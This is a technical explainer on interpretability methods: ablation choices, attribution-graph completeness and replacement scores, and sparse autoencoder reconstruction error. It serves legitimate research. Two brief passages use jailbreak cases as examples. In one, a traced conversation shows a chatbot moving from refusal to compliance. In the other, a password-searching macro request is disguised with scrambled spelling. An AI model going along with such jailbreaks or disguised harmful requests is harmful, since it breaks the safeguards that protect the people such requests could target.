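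Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's connections is useful only because it carries each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, so a circuit found with zero ablation must include it. But replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing the model uses, so a circuit found that way can leave it out.

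An error term can also be set to its mean or to zero. Suppose a feature fires when its input reaches 2.5, and earlier features contribute 2.0. An error adds 1.2 when the subject is singular and 0.8 when it is plural. Mean ablation sets the error's contribution to 1.0 in both cases, so the feature still fires. Zero ablation removes the contribution, so the feature never fires. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the difference between the singular and plural errors matters, while zero ablation tests whether the feature can fire without the error. Zero-ablating an error while keeping all the features is the same as replacing the activation x with its reconstruction x̂.

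Kutsyk and colleagues tried both zero ablation and mean ablation, and their results were not fully consistent. When they ablated errors in a few adjacent layers, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation, while for features the choice made little difference. They took this as rough evidence that the errors contain information shared by all the prompts in the task, which mean ablation preserves. But in the restoration experiment, zero ablation gave higher scores than mean ablation. Restoring the top 100 features in layers 16 to 19 even brought faithfulness back to 1.0, a result they found counter-intuitive.

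Mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). But the circuits in that paper, which come from models trained to have few connections, were still not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. This stricter test swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter.

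The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less when researchers ablate the circuit itself and compare the damage across tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the accuracy drops under the two methods. It tested attention heads, MLPs and neurons, but not SAE features.

Papers also differ in how they treat errors when testing an SAE circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* follows Marks and colleagues and includes an error term in the circuit if its estimated effect is large enough. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) excludes reconstruction errors when it runs Marks and colleagues' method, for a fair comparison with its own method. Two papers can therefore both report "faithfulness" for feature circuits that rely to different degrees on error terms, which the SAE's features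 don't explain.

### Does one circuit describe a whole task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds two tests. A circuit is consistent if the same nodes recur across prompts for one task, and specific if ablating it harms performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit would. The study applied both tests to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the two-name sentences above.

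For each prompt, it computes the error terms on the unaltered run and holds them fixed while it sets chosen features to zero. The errors are large, with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on these prompts ranging from 0.06 in the first layer to 0.53 in layer 22. The tests therefore show which features the model needs when all the errors are left in place.

Holding the errors fixed could make features look less important than they are. In the original model, ablating a feature in layer 5 would also change the errors in later layers. When the errors are fixed, they keep the values they had while the feature was active, so they can still carry information that the feature helped to produce.

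For each prompt, the study selected the 10% of features with the largest estimated effects, counting only features that differed between the prompt and an altered version of it. A task's circuit consisted of the features selected on at least half its prompts. These shared features made up only 17.3% of a typical prompt's own circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were far more consistent, at 91–100%. Dictionaries four times as wide didn't improve consistency on the three tasks where the study tried them.

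Feature circuits did better on specificity. On average, ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3 percentage points more of the task's original accuracy than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The difference was similar for neuron circuits, at 29.7 points, but circuits of heads and MLPs showed no such difference. The main advantage of feature circuits over neuron circuits was their smaller size, an average of 226 features per task compared with 2,242 neurons.

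On the two-name sentences, the task circuit missed the features that determine the name. Ablating the 256 features shared across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. The study concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. Both ablations left the error terms intact, so the error terms weren't enough to produce the right name without the prompt's own top features.

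## How do attribution graphs measure what their features explain?

An attribution graph keeps every error as a node and records how strongly each node affects the others. A researcher can therefore trace the influence on an output backwards and calculate how much of it starts at the input tokens and how much at errors. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the result in two scores. They also use a stricter test that needs no graph, leaving out the errors to see whether the model can run on the features alone.

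### Running the model on features alone

For this test, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model. At every layer, it replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to that layer. Attention works as usual.

The features' errors accumulate because nothing corrects them. A slightly wrong output at an early layer changes the residual stream, so later features receive activations that the original model would not have produced. One of these features may fall just short of its threshold and output nothing. The CLT was also trained only on activations from the original model, so the altered activations are unfamiliar inputs.

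Ameisen and colleagues ran the test on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the prompts. Smaller CLTs matched less often.

The prompts were short random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding the books in it. One, from a patent, ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The test included only passages on which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed tokens described in the paper as "boring".

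These two conditions probably affect the match rate in opposite directions. Leaving out very confident predictions makes the test harder, because those should be the easiest to preserve. Leaving out wrong predictions makes it easier, because in those cases several tokens are often nearly tied and a small error can change which one comes first. So the match rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 50%.

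The CLT's reconstruction error was fairly small, averaging about 11.5%, yet the top token changed on half the prompts. Part of the reason is that the test only checks whether the top token stays the same. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny change can count as a complete failure. A replacement model that lowers the right token's probability from 79% to 35% can still pass.

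### Adding the errors back

Because the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues explain individual outputs with a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and the output of every MLP. In the local model, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values. At each layer and token position, they subtract the features' output from the recorded MLP output and add the difference to the local model as a constant.

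Every activation and output probability then equals the original. As with an SAE's error term, this exact match is not evidence that the features are good. A CLT with no active features would match too, because the errors would contain the entire output of every MLP. The match also does not show that the two models would respond in the same way if someone changed a feature. Checking that requires perturbation tests.

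### Nodes and edges

A feature has a separate node in the graph for each token position where it is active, and the graph also has nodes for possible next tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open implementation of the method by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

The edge from a feature s to a later node t is

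edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activity of s and w is the amount that one unit of this activity adds to t's input. With attention patterns and normalisation fixed, w is a sum over every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and the attention heads. An error or an input token has no activity to multiply, so its edge uses the whole vector directly.

Suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activity of 2, and another feature reads from the same token position in layer 6. A CLT feature can write to several layers, so the first feature affects the second through what it writes to layers 3, 4 and 5. If the dot products of those three decoder directions with the second feature's encoder direction are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, then w is their sum, 0.6, and the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The edges into a feature always add up to its pre-activation, so if other features contribute 1.0,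 input tokens 0.5 and errors 0.3, the second feature's pre-activation is 3.0.

One of the paper's graphs shows how 18L completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its three main routes start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing the model's attention, which a graph with fixed attention patterns can't show.

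### From edges to influence

Much of the influence on an output is indirect, so the scores have to count whole paths. The calculation starts from the unsigned shares introduced earlier, which add up to 1 for each node's inputs. In the layer 6 example, the first feature's edge of 1.2 becomes a share of 0.4, and the errors' 0.3 becomes a share of 0.1. The shares go into a matrix A, where each node has a row for its inputs and a column for its outputs.

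A contains the influence that travels in one step. Its square, A², multiplies the shares along every two-step path and adds up the results, A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Influence only runs forwards through the model, so no path loops and the series comes to an end. The output's row of B gives the influence of every node on the output. If the graph has several possible next tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability.

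Consider a graph with one input token, two features and one output:

- F1 takes 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from an error.
- F2 takes 0.7 from F1 and 0.3 from an error.
- The output takes 0.6 from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.2 from an error.

The influence on the output, with the three errors added together, is as follows.

| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
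| F2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Token | 0 | 0.16 | 0.336 | 0.496 |
| Errors | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.504 |

The output gets three times as much direct input from F2 as from F1, but F1 has slightly more influence overall because it also supplies most of F2's input. The token and the errors have no inputs of their own, so every path starts at one of them, and their totals add up to 1.

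### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from input tokens to the output through features alone. In the example it is 0.496. A path that starts at an error counts as unexplained, even if it then passes through many well-understood features.

The completeness score considers each node's inputs separately. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the share of a node's inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1, so in the example

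completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.6 + 0.62) = 1.716 ÷ 2.22 ≈ 0.77

About half of the influence on this output starts at errors, but the graph's completeness is 0.77. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

The two scores are closely related. The 2.22 in the calculation is also the average number of steps in a path to the output, weighted by influence, and in general

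completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) ÷ (average path length)

Longer paths therefore raise completeness even if they explain nothing more. Suppose F1 reaches F2 through an extra feature that copies F1. The average path grows to 2.64 steps and completeness rises to 0.81, but the replacement score stays at 0.496.

The same thing seems to happen in real graphs. 18L completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT graph for this prompt has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The formula gives an average path length of about 2.0 steps for the CLT graph and 2.9 for the other. The second graph's longer paths kept its completeness almost as high, although far more of its influence came from errors.

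Completeness also depends on whether the average includes nodes without inputs. Tokens and error nodes take no input from errors, so including them would count them as fully explained and raise the example's score from 0.77 to 0.84. No graph could then score below 0.5, even one whose output had an error as its only input. The scores for the "telephone" prompt probably leave these nodes out, because including them would imply that paths average about one step and rarely pass through features.

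### What pruning costs

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the strongest edges in the same way, up to 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI uses the same thresholds by default.

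Pruning lowers the scores because anything the removed nodes contributed then counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues report these results for another acronym prompt, which 18L completes with the last letters of "International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

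Removing one node can also cut other nodes' paths to the output. In the small example, F2 has less influence than F1. Removing it leaves F1 with only its direct edge to the output, which has a weight of 0.2. The replacement score then falls from 0.496 to 0.16, and completeness falls from 0.77 to 0.30.

Published diagrams are usually even simpler than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues group related features and draw only the parts of the graph that they find most noteworthy. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. A reported completeness score of 0.70 therefore may not apply to the diagram.

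Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused the user's requests, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced their graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They then selected a short chain by hand, from features for AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through one for jailbreak prompts, to one for repetitive text. The chain is easy to follow, but readers could infer little from a high score for the full graph about how much of the nonsense this chain explains.

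### When errors cluster near the input

A single score also doesn't show where in the graph the errors are. In the earlier example of a disguised request for a password-searching macro, the graph showed the refusal features, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

Suppose, to simplify, that the output gets all of its input from a refusal feature. The refusal feature gets 0.9 of its input from a feature for harmful requests and 0.1 from an error, and the harmful-request feature gets all of its input from errors on the scrambled words. The replacement score is 0 because no path leads from the input tokens to the output. Completeness is still 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.66, close to the default acronym graph's 0.70.

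The graph would correctly show that the model refused because it had detected a harmful request, but not how it recognised the request through the scrambled spelling. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes. This problem might not show up in the completeness score alone, so it helps to report both scores and check which tokens the errors are on.

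An average over ordinary text wouldn't reveal the problem either. Ameisen and colleagues averaged scores over 260 of their Pile passages, and few such passages would resemble deliberately scrambled text.

### Scores reported in 2026

Some newer scores are much higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training CLTs and reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. A GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77.

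This doesn't show that CLTs have improved since Ameisen and colleagues' work, because the models are different and naming an opposite may take fewer or simpler steps than continuing a passage from a patent. The features in *CLT-Forge* explained only about 70–80% of the variance, apparently a worse reconstruction than the largest 18L CLT's, yet the replacement scores are higher than the 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt. Draye and colleagues also tried training CLTs to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they train on reconstruction error as a substitute.

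Long conversations are harder to graph because the number of active features grows with every token. To reduce this number, Der and colleagues average a model's activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. Their graphs have one node per feature for each turn and layer. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens would have about 5,000 candidate nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 if each token had its own nodes.

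One study compared three kinds of SAE by scoring unpruned attribution graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B. Turn-averaged SAEs had the lowest completeness and replacement scores, ordinary SAEs trained on single tokens scored higher, and a "nested" SAE scored highest on both. In the nested SAE, half of the features must be able to reconstruct the turn's average by themselves, while the full set reconstructs each token. The ranking was the same for conversations of two, four and six turns.

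Both scores rose as the conversations got longer, even though the model and the SAEs stayed the same. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that tokens may have a smaller share of the total influence. The second explanation fits the replacement score poorly, since that score would fall if tokens lost influence relative to errors. Whatever the cause, comparing two methods could be misleading if one was tested on longer conversations.

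These scores are even harder to compare with those for CLTs. Der and colleagues used SAEs at only four layers, so errors could enter the graph only there. In a CLT graph, errors can enter at every layer with an MLP. The errors also differ, since an SAE's error is part of an activation and a CLT's is part of an MLP's output.

The strict test has also produced a much higher figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen-3 models manage a memory of facts about a user. The models extract facts from conversations, decide whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts, and use them to answer questions. On these tasks, replacement models built from per-layer transcoders had the same top token as the original models on 97.3–98.7% of prompts, depending on model size, and their full probability distributions were also very close.

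The two studies used different kinds of prompts, so their results don't show that transcoders went from matching half the time to matching nearly always. Each prompt in the memory study ends partway through a structured answer. In the decision task, the next token should be one of four actions, so a replacement model can get many details wrong and still rank the same action first. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed every prediction with a confidence of 80% or more.

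Mao and colleagues describe a replacement model that includes an error term for each input. If the agreement test kept those terms, near-perfect agreement would result from how the model was built and show little about the features.

Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuit for extracting facts or answering from memory in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They argue that its 98.7% agreement on the next token rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the features could lead to the right token without representing the steps that the original model takes. If the test included errors, those could also have supplied whatever the features lacked.

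### What counts as explained

Even for a single graph, both scores depend on how the method handles negative edges. In the earlier example, with inputs of +6 and −4 from features and +1 from an error, features supplied 67% of the total when signs were kept and 91% when absolute values were used. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. That version ignores suppression, so a feature's role in preventing a wrong answer would not count.

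Contributions from features can cancel, just as those from errors can. If an input token adds 3 to the output through one feature and subtracts 3 through another, the scores count both paths in full. If the graph had no errors, its replacement score would be perfect even though these two contributions cancel.

A more basic limitation is that the scores count any input from a feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands the feature. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues group several features under "Michael Jordan", one of which activates more strongly on the word "synergy". They include it because it plays a relevant part in this prompt, but it would raise the scores just as much if they had no idea what it was doing.

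Labels can be wrong even on simple tasks. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums that end in 5. They then checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Correcting the label improved the explanation but could not have changed either score, because both are calculated only from the edges. Most topics have no complete list of inputs to check, so similar mistakes are probably harder to find there.

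In the extreme case, the features would be the MLP's own neurons, with none left out. There would be no reconstruction error, and both scores would be 1, but the graph would be hard to understand because many of the neurons would be polysemantic. A high score is therefore useful only if the features are also reasonably few and understandable.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) calculated these scores for a graph that explains how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their program sorted 458 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "capital", based on how each feature responded to a few related prompts. Counting only the grouped features as explained, the graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A version that people annotated, with 21 features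 in five groups, had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the 49 other states by suppressing the features for the original state and strongly amplifying the Texas features from one of the two versions. This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the program's groups and for 38 with the human ones, so the large gap in replacement scores made almost no difference. That isn't very surprising, because a few well-chosen features can change an answer even if they explain only a small part of how the model normally reaches it.

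Birardi and Paulo also tried choosing features only by their influence in the graph. Swaps of about 100 features chosen this way worked for only 6 of the 49 states. Many of the most influential features presumably had little to do with Texas in particular, though they would still have added to both scores.

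## Does better reconstruction mean a better circuit?

Researchers usually choose a dictionary before they build a circuit, and they judge it mainly by how closely its reconstructions match the original activations. A smaller error should leave less of the circuit unexplained, but the usual measures are averages, so a dictionary can score well and still lose information that a task needs. It can also have features that match nothing in the model, because the measures depend only on the reconstruction as a whole and not on the individual features that make up a circuit.

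### How much do predictions suffer?

Lieberum and colleagues' primary measure is the rise in the model's loss when x̂ replaces x, and FVU is secondary. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.1, this probability typically falls by about 10%.

Because a rise of 0.1 is hard to judge on its own, many papers convert it to "loss recovered":

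loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L_ablated is the loss when x is replaced with zeros or, sometimes, the mean activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than the ablation.

The score depends on the choice of ablation. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If zero ablation raises it to 13, loss recovered is 9.8 ÷ 10 = 0.98. If mean ablation raises it only to 7, loss recovered is 3.8 ÷ 4 = 0.95. The location of the SAE matters even more. An SAE on one attention layer might raise the loss to just 3.02, but if ablating that layer raises it only to 3.1, the SAE scores 0.8, even though it adds a tenth as much loss as the first SAE. Lieberum and colleagues note that mean-ablating the residual stream does far more harm than mean-ablating a single layer, so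 residual-stream SAEs have an easier baseline to beat.

Both measures also ignore every token except the correct one. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, token A 0.7 and token B 0.1. With the reconstruction, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.7. The model now makes a completely different prediction, but its loss hasn't changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities P with the new ones Q over all tokens:

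KL = sum of P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

The KL divergence in this example is about 1.17, while identical predictions would give 0. KL is the better measure when researchers build circuits to explain wrong answers, as they often do, although some differences between unlikely tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining.

A small rise in loss or a low KL is good evidence that x̂ contains most of what later layers need on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence about a circuit. Researchers usually insert one reconstruction at a time, whereas a circuit relies on the features at every layer. Also, two dictionaries that produce the same x̂ from different features get the same score, even though their circuits would have different nodes and edges.

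### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether the length of an error predicts its effect, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions after substituting the SAE's reconstruction, then after substituting a random point at the same distance from the original activation. By this measure, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

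Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors building up across tokens didn't either, since the residual-stream gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as random points, but others did far more. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, so reducing the error further might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

Readers of the post questioned the baseline because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations, and later layers may hardly respond to most of them. One reader thought the result could count slightly in favour of SAEs. If an SAE has the right directions but gets their values slightly wrong, its errors lie along directions that the model uses and should do more damage than random noise.

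Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic errors. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier moved each activation x towards another activation x′. The direction of that move, x′ − x, includes −x, so the move partly erases the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. They used real activations in one version and random activations with the same covariance in the other.

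Against these baselines, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, across SAEs with different L0s, they had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched differences. But Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers that they couldn't explain, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say Gurnee's effect disappeared in the follow-up work.

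The errors are still harmful under the new baseline. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features, some added and some removed. An SAE error therefore does about as much damage as a change of the same length in the model's real content. This fits the idea that errors contain information the model uses, and is a reason not to treat error nodes as noise.

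### How one direction can hide the rest of the error

FVU can be misleading when one direction has nearly all of the variance, as the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs described earlier show. Such a direction arises because a few activation values are enormous at certain tokens, often the first. These "massive activations" come from early MLPs and cause attention heads to attend to those tokens almost regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan call the dominant direction PC1, for first principal component, and the variance in all other directions "content".

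The total FVU is a weighted average of the two parts:

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. Suppose w₁ is 0.95, and an SAE leaves 0.1% of the variance along PC1 and 20% of the content unexplained. Its total FVU is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. A second SAE that leaves 40% of the content unexplained has a total FVU of about 0.021. Both look excellent, although the second misses twice as much content.

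Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with about 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models. The results for four of these models show how misleading the total can be.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
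| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The Gemma SAE has the highest total FVU of the four, five times that of the Pythia SAE. But its content FVU is lower than the Pythia SAE's, and it raises the loss by only a third as much. Content FVU doesn't perfectly predict the increase in loss either, since the Qwen SAE has the highest content FVU but raises the loss half as much as the Pythia SAE.

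PC1 also affects which features look important. An SAE can represent PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Suppose the activation is (14, 0), with PC1 as the first direction. Two features with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with a value of 25, contribute (7, 24) and (7, −24), which add up to (14, 0). Removing the second feature leaves (7, 24), an error of length 25, while removing both leaves (0, 0), an error of length 14. Each feature therefore seems very important on its own, because removing it leaves the other's 24 uncancelled.

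An SAE trained from a different random start may split PC1 differently. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Delisle and Tan then tested whether such features are useful for explaining verb agreement. They chose five of the top 50 features and replaced their values with those from a prompt whose subject had the other grammatical number. The edit succeeded if it switched the model between "is" and "are" and a similar edit based on a noun other than the subject did not. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, it never succeeded. When they left features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the success rate was about 65% with or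 without those features in the ranking.

They had ranked the features by the damage on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues' circuits are probably less vulnerable because their method compares two similar prompts, so a PC1 feature with the same value on both has no estimated effect.

The size of the problem also depends on the dictionary. Content FVU is only 1.02 to 1.05 times total FVU in the original Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma Scope 2, it is typically 2.1 times total FVU. In Qwen-Scope, the ratio is typically 98.8, but it falls to about 1.03 without the 0.8% of activations that have extremely large norms. Qwen-Scope's developers also removed these activations before training.

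Researchers can correct the measure by reporting content FVU separately. They can also remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC1 this way lowered content FVU from 0.330 to 0.218 and the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models it lowered content FVU by less than 5%, so most of the missing content has some other cause.

### Equal error, different information

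Even without a dominant direction, the size of an error doesn't determine what information it removes. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different "readouts" (linear formulas that predict some quantity from an activation).

The proof needs only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two features, one for each direction. The first SAE reconstructs the activations as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the second reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs use one feature per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25.

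We can fit a readout that should output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. Deshpande penalizes large weights in the readouts, so the best one on the original activations outputs 0.5 for the first activation. A readout fitted to the second SAE's reconstructions also outputs 0.5, but one fitted to the first SAE's outputs 0.69. For a readout that should pick out the second activation, the results for the two SAEs are reversed. Neither SAE is better overall, and the right choice depends on which quantity matters.

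In a circuit, the later features are the readouts, and nobody refits them. Suppose a later feature has encoder direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.2. The original activation, (1, 0), gives it an input of 1, so it stays off. The second SAE's reconstruction also gives it exactly 1, but the first SAE's gives it 1.5, which makes it fire.

Deshpande also trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. One SAE in each pair used an ordinary loss, and the other added a term that rewards preserving many readouts at once. The SAEs with the added term distorted readouts 10.6–11.4% less and had slightly lower reconstruction error. Their reconstructions also gave a 1–3% lower average KL on ordinary text when inserted into the model.

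The new SAEs were at least as good as the ordinary ones by these measures. But on the two-name sentences described earlier, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with their reconstructions. The difference was small but in the same direction in all three pairs. A researcher who used average KL to choose an SAE to study this task would have picked the worse one each time.

### Low error with the wrong features

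A circuit needs a reconstruction that keeps the right information, but it also needs that information divided into the right features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test this division on artificial activations built from known features.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on data made from 50 features at right angles in a 100-dimensional space. Some features tended to occur together and others tended not to, and an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the true features. One with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of them, but its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0.

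A smaller example shows why mixing features can lower reconstruction error. Features A and B point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. A and B occur together 80% of the time, giving (1, 1), and each occurs alone 10% of the time. With the true features, the SAE misses one of the two whenever they occur together, so its average squared error is 0.8. A single mixed feature along (1, 1) reconstructs the joint cases perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when A or B occurs alone, for an average of 0.1. But a circuit built with the mixed feature would show both A and B as causes even when only one was present.

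Mixing also occurs between features that rarely appear together, in which case each learned feature tends to include a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature with a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter. In one experiment, they initialized an SAE with the true features but set L0 slightly too low, and training moved the SAE away from those features.

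Papers often compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lowest curve. At low L0, this comparison would reject an SAE with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If so, choosing few active features to keep circuits readable may make the features less accurate.

An SAE with the right L0 can still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a learned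 direction.

The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. It keeps exactly the 20 largest features on every input, while BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. When they made some features much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found only 43%. The other three designs found 7–9%, and nearly all of those features were among the most common. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance.

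These results show that an FVU of about 0.3 is compatible with finding almost no true features, but they don't show this for an FVU of 0.05. The test is also hard, with 32 features for every dimension.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. The restricted SAEs did almost as well, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 and an automated interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90. But the restricted version with the best reconstruction still had considerable room to learn real features. Its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their starting directions (a cosine similarity of 0.8), and at that limit the learned part of a direction is 0.6 times its length.

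An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still give the wrong feature values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE has exactly the right directions, but it gives the features values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same activation. The reconstruction error is zero, even though the SAE gives the strongest feature a fifth of its true value and misses the third.

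In a second example, three directions are 120 degrees apart and the true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The activation is about (0.17, 0.3), and the SAE gives values of 0.3, 0 and 0. It misses two of the three features, and this time the error contains a quarter of the activation's squared length. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that SAEs recover every feature when the true features are so sparse that two are almost never active together.

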